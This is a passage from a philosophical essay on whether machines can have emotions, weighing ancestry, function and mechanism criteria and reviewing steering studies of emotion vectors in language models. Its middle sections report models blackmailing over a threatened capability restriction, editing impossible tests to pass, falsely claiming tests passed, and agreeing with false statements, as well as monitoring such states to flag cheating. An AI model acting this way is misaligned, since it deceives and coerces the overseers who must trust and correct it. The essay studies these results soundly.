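A thought experiment separates the two readings. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, some of the matter there forms a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced this duplicate, "Swampman", in 1987. Suppose Swampman walks out of the swamp, sees a snake and jumps back. The question is whether it is afraid.

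Adolphs and Andler say the duplicate would not have emotions, at least at first. They think we identify an emotion partly by what it is for, and the duplicate has no history that could determine this. It would insist that it was afraid and behave exactly like the original person, but nothing in its past has caused its emotional behaviour or followed from it. They add that this might change quickly once the duplicate began to interact with the world, even briefly.

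Khalidi discusses related claims by Davidson and the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Davidson thought that the duplicate would mean nothing by its words until it had a history of contact with the things they refer to. Millikan, who described a similar case in 1984, held that such a being would have no fears because its evolutionary history would be wrong. A few days of ordinary life might therefore satisfy Davidson, and perhaps Adolphs and Andler, but the duplicate could never acquire the evolutionary history that Millikan requires.

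The ancestry criterion is as strict as Millikan's early view, and it has a strange consequence. If two such duplicates had a child, the child would not descend from any animal before them. It could grow up in an ordinary town and run from dogs, but by this criterion neither it nor its children would ever be afraid, as long as the family had children only with other duplicates.

Scarantino objects that Adolphs and Andler mix two senses of "function", and thinks they should allow that the duplicate has emotions. If we can tell an emotion's function from present capacities, the duplicate has the same emotions as the original because it has the same capacities. If only past selection determines that function, we can't discover it by observing what people and animals do now.

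Scarantino's reply is persuasive if the aim is to explain and predict. A neuroscientist who treated the duplicate's state as human fear would correctly predict which parts of its brain were active, what a sedative would do and how fast its heart would beat. The argument from causal depth therefore gives a reason to include the duplicate, even though it has no ancestors.

Origin sometimes matters even when a copy is perfect. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, because a central bank did not issue it. Origin matters in this case because people could not trust the currency if anyone could print it. Defenders of the constitutive reading need a similar explanation of why origin matters for fear, and the needs of neuroscience don't provide one.

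Real machines also differ from Swampman in having a history. Adolphs and Andler accept that human engineering can give a state its function, so on their view a robot designed to protect itself has a stronger claim to emotion than Swampman does. They require some history that gives the state a function, but that history need not include an animal ancestor.

### Does training count as selection?

Engineers do not design every part of a modern AI system. They train a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights. In the most common method, a program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and changes the weights to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network may contain internal states that nobody planned. If one persisted because it reduced errors, we might say that training selected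 it.

Griffiths's standard for selected functions in biology is stricter, because it requires "a lineage of copies that has a history of selection". Successive versions of a network form something like a lineage, since each is a slightly altered copy of the one before. But natural selection works on a population of variants, some of which leave more offspring than others, and this kind of training usually has only one version at a time, so there are no variants to select between.

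Reinforcement learning is closer to selection. Here a system tries different responses, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. If a fraction *p* of a population has a trait, those animals have an average of *w* offspring, and the whole population has an average of *w̄*, then natural selection changes *p* in one generation by

*p*(*w* − *w̄*) / *w̄*

In one simple form of reinforcement learning, the system gives each response a score, and responses with higher scores are more likely. If a response has probability *p* and earns reward *r*, and the average reward is *r̄*, then training changes its score on average by

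*αp*(*r* − *r̄*)

where *α* is the speed of learning. Both rules favour whatever does better than average. Suppose half of a population retreats from danger and has 1.2 offspring each, while the rest stay put and have one. The share that retreats rises from 50% to about 54.5%. Now suppose a robot retreats half the time, earning a reward of 1 for retreating and 0 for staying. Its score for retreating rises by 0.25*α*, and its score for staying falls by the same amount. In the first case the animals stay the same and their proportions change. In the second, one robot changes its habits.

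Whether training gives a state a selected function therefore depends partly on how we define the term. If the state only has to exist because of its past effects, training can give it one. Scarantino counts learning as well as evolution among the histories that can provide a function. If the definition also requires competing variants that reproduce, the most common kind of training does not qualify, though developers who train several models and build the next generation from the best one come closer.

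What the state was selected for also matters. Training might favour a state in a robot because it prevented damage, much as fear does for animals. A language model's state might instead have survived because it helped the model predict what frightened characters say. Even if both states have selected functions, only the robot's is much like fear's.

None of this affects the second premise. If the octopus evolved its response to danger separately, that response has a selected function but is not homologous to ours. Training can at most give a machine's response a selected function too. That helps the machine meet a functional criterion that requires a history, but it does not give the machine an animal ancestor.

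### What counts as descent?

The third premise is clearly true of the warehouse robot with the one-line rule, whose designers copied nothing from any animal, but less clearly true of machines that copy living things. Traits have ancestors only in the sense that parts of a parent correspond to parts of its offspring, so we need to know what kind of connection makes two parts correspond in the way ancestry requires.

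The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1982 that homology is correspondence caused by continuity of information. This covers ordinary inheritance, since parents pass on information that guides their offspring's development. It also covers the repeated vertebrae in one spine, which grow from copies of the same developmental program. The definition does not require the information to travel in genes, or even in living cells.

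Griffiths suggests that definitions of homology based on information are incomplete until someone explains what the information is. The only version researchers could apply now would look for shared gene activity, which could wrongly classify the eyes of mammals and flies as homologous.

Research on inheritance gives some support to a broad view of descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* describes research on several mechanisms of heredity, genetic and non-genetic. Ereshefsky describes how the biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb classify the ways animals inherit behaviour. An animal can receive substances that affect its behaviour, including chemicals its mother has eaten. It can imitate others, as many birds do when they learn songs. It can also learn from others without imitating them, as when birds learned to open milk bottles. But these examples don't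 settle whether learned behaviours are homologous. Ereshefsky also notes an objection that learned similarities are not homologies, presumably because each animal might have acquired the behaviour independently.

A defender of the third premise could insist that real descent requires biological reproduction. But suppose scientists recorded a mouse's entire genome on a computer, made new DNA from the record, and used it to grow another mouse. Few people would say that this mouse couldn't be afraid because its genes had once been a computer file. The defender can reply that the new mouse still grew from a living egg cell, which no computer program does. That difference is real, but relying on it changes the question from whether there was an unbroken line of parents to how the trait developed.

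However, continuity of information can't be enough by itself. A film of a frightened rat carries a great deal of information about the rat's fear, but it copies only the rat's appearance and is not afraid. We therefore have to ask whether a machine has copied people's words for emotions, their dispositions to behave in certain ways, or the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. A machine can copy some of these without the others, as the table shows.

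| System | Emotion words | Behavioural dispositions | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation of a human brain | Copied | Copied | Copied, apart from the cells themselves |
| Model trained on human text | Copied | Partly copied, as far as they show in writing | Not copied directly |
| Model that starts from another model's weights | Copied from that model | Copied, then modified | Copied, then modified |
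| New model trained on another model's outputs | Copied from that model | Largely copied | Not copied directly |

A brain emulation is the strongest counterexample to the third premise. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but in principle a team could scan one in enough detail to record its cells and connections, and run the result as a computer program. The program's response to a snake would correspond to the original person's because information about that person's circuits had passed into it. On Van Valen's definition, the two responses would be homologous at the level of circuits and computations. The same would be true of a warehouse robot whose engineers had copied a rat's threat circuit, though only for that circuit.

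An emulation might even inherit a selected function it could no longer carry out, as the wing feathers of the nearly flightless duck have. Without a body, for example, it might still send signals to speed up the heart. Moss's argument is also weaker here, because an emulated person would probably begin with the original's interest in courtship, status and children, even with no way to act on that interest.

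A model trained on text has a weaker connection to human fear. Information passed from human fear to the model through what people wrote about being afraid, but a description of fear contains very little about the circuits in the writer's brain. Many mechanisms could produce the same sentences. If the model's mechanism turned out to match ours, the most likely explanation would be that the task had few good solutions, which would make the match an analogy.

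A young bird learns its song from adults, but it inherits biologically the brain and vocal organs that make the song. A language model receives only the equivalent of the song. Brian Hall advises stating the level of every homology. The model's way of writing about fear might be homologous to ours as a pattern of language, even if none of its states is homologous to ours as a response to danger. Emotions that consist largely of following a cultural script might be an exception, because the text a model learns from contains much of what people themselves learned.

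Machines can also be homologous to one another. Developers often make a new model by further training the weights of an old one, which resembles descent with modification. According to Khalidi, Millikan includes some artifacts, such as the 1969 Plymouth Valiant car, among "copied kinds", whose members resemble one another because people copied them from each other or from the same template. Makers keep copying a design partly because earlier copies did their job well.

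The argument from causal depth applies within such a family of models. If researchers find how one model represents danger, they have good reason to expect something similar in a second model that started from its weights. They have less reason to expect it in a model trained only on the first one's outputs, because that training copied the behaviour but not the mechanism that produced it. But even a close match between two related models would show only that they inherited the state from the same earlier model. To connect it to human fear, researchers would still have to show that the earlier model had copied more from people than their words.

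## Emotion representations in language models under the three criteria

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al.), published by Anthropic in April 2026, bears on whether a model has copied more from people than their words. The study identified internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Strengthening or weakening some of these representations changed what the model did, including how often it resorted to blackmail.

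### Finding a vector for each emotion

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer the token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space, or vectors, that correspond to concepts. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes how Sofroniew and colleagues found theirs:

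1. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with a given emotion, without naming the emotion. With 12 stories for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics, there were 205,200 in all.
2. They ran the stories through the model and recorded the activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They skipped the opening of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
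3. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for all 171. What remained for "desperate" was whatever set the desperate stories apart from the rest.
4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main ways in which those activations varied, and removed these from every vector.

The representation of desperation is active at a token to the extent that the token's activation points in the direction of the "desperate" vector.

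The vectors formed a pattern familiar from psychology. They differed most along a dimension that correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81), and second most along one that correlated with ratings of arousal, meaning how agitated or calm an emotion is (0.66).

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the vectors on other text, including public documents and conversations. In their test with emotional scenarios, the correlation was 0.87 when they read the vectors at the start of the model's reply and 0.59 at the end of the user's message. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust describes a case in which "desperate" became active as the model detected that it had used much of its computing budget for a task. The model then reasoned that it needed to be efficient. Here the representation responded to the model's own situation rather than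 to a story about someone else.

### Steering the model

Researchers can test whether a representation affects behaviour by steering, which means adding its vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that the emotion representations predicted Claude's preferences and that steering changed those preferences. Hollowell notes that Sofroniew and colleagues also shifted the preferences of a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant.

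The blackmail result comes from a simulated company in which the model faced a threat to restrict its capabilities and had information about an extramarital affair. Without steering, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards desperation raised this to 72%, and steering away from it lowered it to 0%.

Later papers report the same three rates but describe the interventions differently. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe raising "desperate" while suppressing "calm", and then doing the reverse. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two separate interventions, in which raising "desperate" gave 72% and raising "calm" gave 0%. If the second description is right, the 0% shows the effect of raising "calm" but not the effect of lowering "desperate" alone. The rates also come from an early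 version of the model that Anthropic never released, so they don't describe the model people used.

The "desperate" representation also affected cheating on programming tasks. When no legitimate program could pass the tests, the model sometimes changed them, a form of "reward hacking". The representation was more likely to be active when it did this, and raising it caused the model to cheat where it normally would not. Raising "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more likely to agree with false statements.

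Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", which they define as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after human emotions", driven by abstract representations of emotion concepts. They add that this doesn't mean the model has or experiences emotions as a human does. Their claim is weaker than the one a functionalist such as Adolphs or Andler would want to test, because a pattern modelled on desperation might copy only part of desperation's causal role.

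### Replications in other models

Several groups have looked for the same structure in other models. Hollowell repeated the extraction as closely as possible on Gemma 2 27B, a base model from Google. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models trained as assistants, and nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200.

| Model | Correlation with human valence ratings | Correlation with human arousal ratings |
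|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two smaller models are the best from any layer and either of two sets of stories, so they are slightly inflated. Valence replicated well, but arousal replicated less reliably. The arousal figure fell to 0.21 or below in both smaller models when Apertus-8B had written the stories. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated in Gemma 2, because it appeared only in some layers and only with the full set of 171 emotions.

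These results show that different models learn similar relations between emotion concepts, but this is weak evidence that any of them has an emotion. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with valence in the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the model processes any context, so part of the pattern reflects the words themselves.

Steering has also worked in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports steering effects in models with as few as 124 million parameters. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered a model between joy and anger, and three raters who didn't know which way it had been steered all recognized the intended tone. But steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity, and changing a model's tone is a much smaller effect than changing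 its decisions.

The closest parallel to the desperation result is in *Breaking Bad*, by Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026). They built a vector for "task badness" from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. No story involved cheating. To check the vector, they told each of three models that its program had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N, up to about ten failures, but not with M, so the vector wasn't just responding to larger numbers.

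They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests. On one task, Qwen3.6-27B cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting a moderate amount of the task badness vector cut this to 39%, and subtracting twice as much cut it to zero. On another task, adding the vector raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The other models fitted the pattern less well. Task badness in GPT-OSS-20B was about as high when the model failed honestly as when it cheated. In Gemma-4-31B it rose before cheating on one set of tasks but not on another.

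### Are these only concepts of emotion?

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Sofroniew and colleagues found emotions. They argue that in humans, the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and situations, because people assemble emotions anew each time. A consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like a learned concept of fear than fear itself.

This contrast between brains and models comes partly from the method. Averaging always yields one vector per emotion, however much the individual cases vary. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the average for all emotions was (0, 0). Stories about heights produce (2, 0), and stories about a violent rival produce (0, 2). The average for fear is (1, 1), and both kinds of story extend about 1.4 in that direction. A researcher would find a single fear vector that was active in every frightening story, although the two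 kinds of fear had no other activity in common. Some brain-imaging studies of averaged patterns also find consistent signatures, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. A fair comparison would measure how much individual activations vary in both the model and people.

Variability is also a strange requirement, because it describes how human brains produce emotions. If an animal had one dedicated circuit that worked the same way every time it met a predator, nobody would cite that regularity as evidence that it wasn't afraid. Goldenberg and Gross themselves accept that emotions need not take any particular physical form. They think a group facing a threat can have a collective fear that no single body contains.

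Their suspicion that the vectors are concepts has better support from how the vectors were extracted. Sofroniew and colleagues used stories about other people, and a system that merely understood desperation would also have such representations, just as a therapist listening to a desperate client represents desperation without being desperate.

A system represents an emotion if it has a state that carries information about that emotion, and it is in the emotion, in the regulating sense, if it has a state that plays the emotion's causal role in its own behaviour. One state could do both, so showing that a vector encodes a concept doesn't settle whether it is also something like an emotion. The steering results bear on whether it is, because the "desperate" vector changed what the model did as well as what it wrote about. According to Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, Anthropic found that desperation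 could drive cheating without any trace of emotion in the text.

There is some evidence that language models learn to represent valence earlier in training than they learn to act on it. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B. The base version already represented valence in nearly the same direction as the finished assistant, but its subsequent choices hardly depended on valence. That dependence appeared mainly during preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. However, Anthropic successfully steered a base model's preferences, which suggests that the two stages are not always so separate.

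### Do the representations reorganize processing?

Goldenberg and Gross also argue that an emotion changes how a system processes information. Fear narrows people's attention, speeds up their decisions and makes them readier to act. These changes last for an episode and fade as the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's emotion representations influence its output only as any other feature of the context would, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure.

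A fixed structure doesn't rule out reorganization. A person's brain keeps almost the same wiring during a sudden fright, and what changes is the activity. A language model also has a process called attention, which determines how much each earlier token affects the current one, and the weights it assigns depend on the activations. Suppose two earlier passages, one about a threat and one about a routine task, have equal scores and so receive half the weight each. If an emotion vector raised the threat's score by 2, its share would become

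e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

The network's structure would be the same, but its attention would have narrowed. This is a possibility, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not show that "desperate" has this effect. Researchers could test this by comparing attention weights with and without steering. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) similarly concludes that there is strong evidence so far that the representations have effects, but not that they produce the coordinated changes in appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of emotion.

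There is more evidence about speed and motivation. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so the natural measure of its decision speed is the number of attempts it makes before changing its approach. In *Breaking Bad*, raising task badness made Qwen stop trying honest solutions sooner, and lowering it made the runs that didn't cheat keep trying honestly until they reached the submission limit. The model identified the tests as impossible in both cases. Its assessment of the problem stayed the same while its persistence changed, which is close to what Goldenberg and Gross mean by a shift in motivation.

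Very strong steering changed the assessment too. When the researchers subtracted the most task badness, Qwen repeatedly reported that the tests had passed in 13 of 20 runs, even right after a message that they had failed. But its general abilities also began to decline at that strength, so the false reports may be due to damage to the model and not a separate effect of the state.

Berg and Kaiser tested motivation more directly by giving OLMo-2-32B a tool that switched off steering. They did not tell the model what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and 21% under weaker negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under steering in random directions. The experiment didn't rule out that the model was responding to the gloomy text it had just written. Even so, a general dislike of interference would not easily explain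 the difference between negative and random steering.

### Does an effect on later text count as persistence?

An emotion normally outlasts its cause. This is hard to test in a language model because the cause usually remains in the text the model is processing. After ten failed attempts, for example, the record of all ten is still there when the model begins the eleventh. If the "desperate" representation is active at that point, it may be a new response to that record rather than a state that has persisted. The fruit fly experiment avoided this problem because the shadow left the arena.

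The model's own writing can also carry an effect forward. If steering makes the model write that the situation is hopeless, it will process those words at every later step. The text is more like a message than a lasting emotion, because any other model that read it might also respond to it. A functionalist could argue that the text is part of the system, so the state persists in it. But if someone writes a despairing diary entry, sleeps well and despairs again on rereading it, the diary has restarted the despair, which did not last through the night.

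To show persistence, researchers need to keep the text the same and vary only what happened inside the model. Berg and Kaiser did this with seven models. Without steering, each model wrote short passages about two places with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had the model reprocess the passages and steered it towards positive or negative valence only during those about one zone. They then switched off the steering and asked which zone the model would continue in.

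A model caches intermediate results from earlier tokens and uses them when processing later ones. The words were identical in every condition, so only the cache could carry the effect. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone, and negative steering had the opposite effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also found that steering at a single token often affects much later output, but did not establish whether hidden activity or the generated text carried the effect forward.

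The Berg and Kaiser experiment shows that a hidden trace of valence can last. The trace may not be a lasting emotion, because it could be a memory that one zone is bad. An octopus may likewise avoid the chamber where it was injured after the pain has stopped. To establish a lasting emotion, researchers would need to show that the trace affected unrelated choices while it lasted, as a frightened animal stays jumpy wherever it goes.

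In Qwen, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model cheated, then fell almost to its level in runs with solvable tasks. In runs where Qwen failed without cheating, it stayed high to the end. Task badness seemed to track whether the problem was still unsolved. It wasn't simply a count of failures, because the earlier ones were still part of the run when it fell. It faded when the problem went away, as Goldenberg and Gross say an emotion should.

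### Whose desperation is it?

Even a state with all these features might belong to a character and not to the model. A base model learns to continue stories and conversations, which requires it to track what the people in them feel. Developers then train it to write the part of a helpful assistant. On this view, "Claude" is a character, and the "desperate" vector helps the model predict what that character would do next. The model could represent the character's desperation without feeling it, as a calm novelist can when writing about a desperate blackmailer.

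Some of the evidence fits this view. Zare reports that Claude's vectors for the present speaker's emotions overlap with those from stories about other people, although Claude represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. Berg and Kaiser also repeated their experiment with passages in which someone called Maya visited the zones. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own later choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never visited either zone. The valence seems to have attached to the zone regardless of who visited it.

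*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether models attribute injected states to themselves. It steered models towards sadness or fear while asking about their own state, and while they judged a neutral passage by someone else. The models named the injected emotion more often in reports about themselves than in judgements of the passage in only six of 20 comparisons. If steering towards fear makes a model report fear in someone else's text at least as readily as in itself, the steering vector may be adding the idea of fear to whatever the model is processing.

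Other representations seem to concern the model more specifically. According to Berg and Kaiser, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) identified a vector in 25 models that responds to harm directed at the model but not at the user. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) discusses a vector that Han and colleagues found in models trained with reinforcement learning, which appears to estimate how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Its cosine similarity to the main valence dimension of the emotion vectors was only 0.12, so the two are far from identical. A state that tracks the system's own success would be a better candidate for the model's own emotion than one extracted from fiction.

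The comparison with a novelist is also imperfect because a novelist has aims of her own and can stop writing to answer the phone. When Claude edits a test file "in character", the file really changes. If nothing else in the system has separate aims that could override the character's, then the character's desperation regulates everything the system does, and a functionalist would have little reason to attribute it only to the character.

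Researchers could test whether representing a person's desperation affects a model's own behaviour by asking it to write about a desperate person while it works on a difficult programming task. If the model only represents the person's desperation, it should cheat on the task no more than usual. If it cheats more, the representation also affects its behaviour. The size of the effect would matter, because people are also influenced by other people's moods.

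### Desperation under each criterion

| Criterion | What it asks | What the evidence shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Does the state descend from the same ancestral trait as human desperation? | The model learned the concept from human writing | Evidence that it inherited the state as well as the words |
| Function | Do threats and failures cause it, and does it lead to hasty or reckless attempts to escape them? | It responds to a shrinking budget and raises cheating and blackmail | Coordinated changes in attention and memory, and proof that it outlasts its cause |
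| Mechanism | Do the same kinds of parts, activities and organization produce it? | A known vector influences behaviour | An account of what produces desperation in either humans or the model |

Of the three criteria, ancestry most clearly rules out counting a language model's emotion representations as emotions, unless copying from human text counts as a kind of descent. For desperation, it is also hard to say what the model would have to inherit. Human desperation is not a standard example of an affect program. It may be related to the state of a cornered rat that fights back, but it can also build up over months of debt, which looks more like one of Griffiths's complex emotions. A defender of the criterion would first have to trace the ancestry of desperation in people.

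The mechanism criterion is difficult to apply because a vector shows where a model encodes something but not how it computes it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, went further by identifying circuits for emotional expression, which they could adjust to make a model express a chosen emotion more than 99% of the time. But expressing an emotion such as desperation in text is only one of its effects. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed eight emotion directions from two small models and tested how well the models could still classify tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than when they removed random directions of matched size, and the researchers did not conclude that the mechanism was specifically emotional. In *how emotions affect llms*, Luo Lab calls it debatable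 whether emotional computations in these models can teach us about those in brains.

The functional case is the strongest, because the state has some of the right causes and effects, but its strength depends on whether the state is specifically desperation. In Qwen, subtracting task badness reduced cheating more than subtracting desperation did. The words most closely associated with task badness were about failed attempts and being unable to continue, while those for desperation were about panic and helplessness. But task badness also has an emotional component, and when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues separated it out, subtracting that component reduced cheating more than subtracting the whole vector. The state that drives cheating in Qwen may therefore combine a judgement that the task is failing with something closer to a mood, and "desperation" may be an inexact name for it.

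## Which criterion to use when attributing emotions to machines

Whether "desperation" is a good name for a state that makes a language model cheat depends on what people will infer from the name. An operator may want to know whether the model is about to cheat, an engineer how it came to do so, and a psychologist which findings about desperate people also apply to it. Someone concerned for the model's welfare will ask whether it suffers. Griffiths holds that categories are natural only relative to certain kinds of property. If so, one criterion may not suit all four people.

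### Predicting behaviour

Suppose an operator leaves Claude working on a program overnight and monitors its "desperate" representation. It becomes more active after each failed test, so she infers that the model is now more likely to cheat and pauses it. The functional criterion supports her inference, which depends only on what the state does. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring to trigger extra checks or a human review. Across seven programming tasks with impossible tests, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it strongly away from desperation and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards it.

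The ancestry criterion would mislead her. Because the model did not inherit its state from any animal, she might decide that the state isn't desperation, expect no desperate behaviour and ignore a useful warning. To apply the mechanism criterion, she would have to wait for an answer that nobody has yet and that she doesn't need.

But a functional label supports only the predictions that someone has checked. In the blackmail experiment, lowering "calm" increased blackmail almost as much as raising "desperate", and either lowering "desperate" or raising "calm" was enough to eliminate it. Sadness, though also unpleasant, made blackmail less common, as did happiness. Moderate anger made it more common, but under extreme anger the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

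The operator should also be careful about predicting how long the model will stay reckless. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors tracked whichever emotion was most relevant to the next few words. Other experiments have found hidden traces of valence that last longer, so she would have to test whether the model stays reckless when it starts a new task.

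### Explaining how behaviour is produced

A functional label leaves out differences between the two cautious warehouse robots. One keeps a running level of alarm, and the other stores sixty sensor readings. Suppose each takes one reading a second. The first relaxes when its alarm drops below 0.0018, which takes a minute after a long danger has pushed the alarm close to 1. The second relaxes when none of its stored readings is high.

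Now a crate wobbles for one second. The first robot's alarm rises only to 0.1, and the robot relaxes after about 39 seconds. The second stays cautious for the full minute. Describing their mechanisms explains this difference, while saying that both robots are afraid does not. The functional label could also mislead an engineer who wanted to make the second robot less timid into looking for an alarm level to turn down, which that robot doesn't have.

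Being able to read an emotion from a language model's activations is weak evidence that the model does anything more sophisticated than associate words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found emotion information even in static word vectors, which represent each word by the same numbers in every context. Its stories, like those of Sofroniew and colleagues, never named the emotion, yet averaging the vectors of a story's words was enough to identify the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

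Steering provides better evidence that desperation was one cause of the cheating. But it doesn't explain how the model entered that state, or why the state led to cheating rather than giving up. To find out, researchers would need to trace the computations before and after the point where they intervened.

### Carrying findings over from humans and animals

Benzodiazepines calm both rats and people. The inference from rats to people has good support because both species inherited the receptors on which the drugs act, though it can still fail, as it did for the CRF1 drugs. The rat findings don't support the claim that something like a benzodiazepine would calm a robot, even one that counts as afraid by the functional criterion, because the robot has nothing for the drug to bind to. The functional criterion is misleading here because it puts the rat and the robot in one category, which suggests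 that a finding about one is evidence about the other.

Other treatments depend on different features, and a machine may share some of them.

| Treatment that reduces fear | What a machine would have to share | Machine that might respond |
|---|---|---|
| A benzodiazepine | GABA receptors | One that contains living nerve tissue |
| Repeating a warning sound without the shock | A similar way of learning | A robot that learns from errors in its predictions |
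| Reassuring words | Learned responses to language | A model trained on human text |

The second treatment, extinction, repeats a sound without the danger that used to follow it. Suppose a robot follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.3 and strongly expects danger after the sound (*V* = 0.97). After hearing the sound ten times without danger, it would have almost no such expectation (*V* = 0.03), so extinction would work on the robot as it does on rats. But in rats the fear often returns weeks later, or when they hear the sound in a different cage. The simple rule does not produce this relapse, so an engineer who expected it because the robot "has fear" would be wrong. A finding about rats applies to a machine only if the machine shares the part of the mechanism responsible for that finding.

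The third treatment might work on a language model because the model has learned from people's writing, including how people respond to pressure and comfort. This reason doesn't depend on biological ancestry or a shared brain mechanism. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, points out that students of the same teacher resemble one another even if they are unrelated. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding "This is very important to my career" to a request changed how models behaved. Findings about how people respond to words are therefore the most promising ones to test on these models. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention can also be useful for them. The general approach may be useful, but that is no reason to expect any particular psychiatric treatment to work.

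### Why ancestry helps with feelings in mammals

If you touch a hot stove, you cry out and pull your hand away because it hurts. If a chimpanzee does the same, you would probably infer that it is in pain too. Sober asks what justifies this inference, given that some other internal state could in principle produce the same behaviour.

Suppose humans and chimpanzees both inherited the behaviour. If both feel pain, the state behind the behaviour need only have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If the chimpanzee has a different state, at least two changes must have occurred. Sober prefers the first explanation because the traits of relatives are correlated. To use invented numbers, suppose a trait in each species has a correlation of 0.9 with the same trait in their common ancestor. If the two lines evolved independently after they split, the correlation between the species is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.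 For more distant relatives, with a correlation of 0.72 along each line, it is about 0.52. This illustrates why the inference is usually stronger for a chimpanzee than for a rat.

The inference is weaker if the behaviour evolved separately in the two species. Some ants take slaves, but that is no reason to think they have the motives of human slave owners. The inference is also weaker if the two species' nervous systems differ in a relevant way. Sober doubts that it works for computers at all, because we share no ancestors with them and have built them to produce certain behaviours.

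Researchers who can examine a mechanism directly need ancestry less as evidence about it. But ancestry remains useful evidence about feelings even after researchers have studied the mechanism closely, because nobody can inspect feelings directly or knows which features of a brain are responsible for them. Mammals inherited so much from their common ancestor that they probably share the relevant features, whatever those are. A machine might match us in every feature researchers have thought to test and still lack one that feelings require.

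### The gaming problem

Machines share no ancestry with us, so we might look for signs of feeling in their behaviour. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which LaMDA, a Google language model, described a "very deep fear" of being turned off. Such a statement would be good evidence of fear if a person made it, but not if a language model did. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain why in an essay reproduced by YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Toronto.

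The gaming problem is that a system trained on human text can reproduce the signs that persuade people it has feelings, whether or not it has any. It need not intend to deceive anyone. LaMDA, for example, was trained to continue text as a person might, and its training text contained many believable descriptions of fear. A system trained to satisfy users could also learn to seem sentient because users like companionship.

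A sign is evidence of a feeling only if it is more likely with the feeling than without it. Suppose a creature that fears death would say so 90% of the time when asked, and one without that fear would say so 1% of the time. Hearing the statement then multiplies the odds of fear by 90. But if a model trained on human text would make the statement 90% of the time whether or not it fears death, hearing it doesn't change the odds.

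The problem extends beyond words. Andrews and Birch describe a robot, built to train doctors, that shows a pained face when someone presses on it too hard. To do this, it only has to register the pressure and produce a programmed expression. The emotion representations inside language models may partly share this weakness. If a model learned them because they helped it predict what emotional people write, we would expect to find them whether or not it felt anything.

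Octopuses did not learn from human text, so Andrews and Birch think that a long and varied list of signs in an octopus is best explained by feeling. They make an exception for a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain. If it showed the signs that had convinced us the animal was in pain, we should take its pain seriously too. A robot that learned to protect itself without human data might also avoid the problem of imitation. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say in their slides that a similar "mimicry argument" does not apply to AI built on other principles.

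The gaming problem removes a reason to believe that language models have feelings, but it does not show that they have none. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) goes further and argues for denying that they are conscious, while remaining agnostic about an imagined AI that presents a harder case. Justifying that denial requires a prior reason to think that language models are unlikely to have feelings.

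### Would the right organization be enough?

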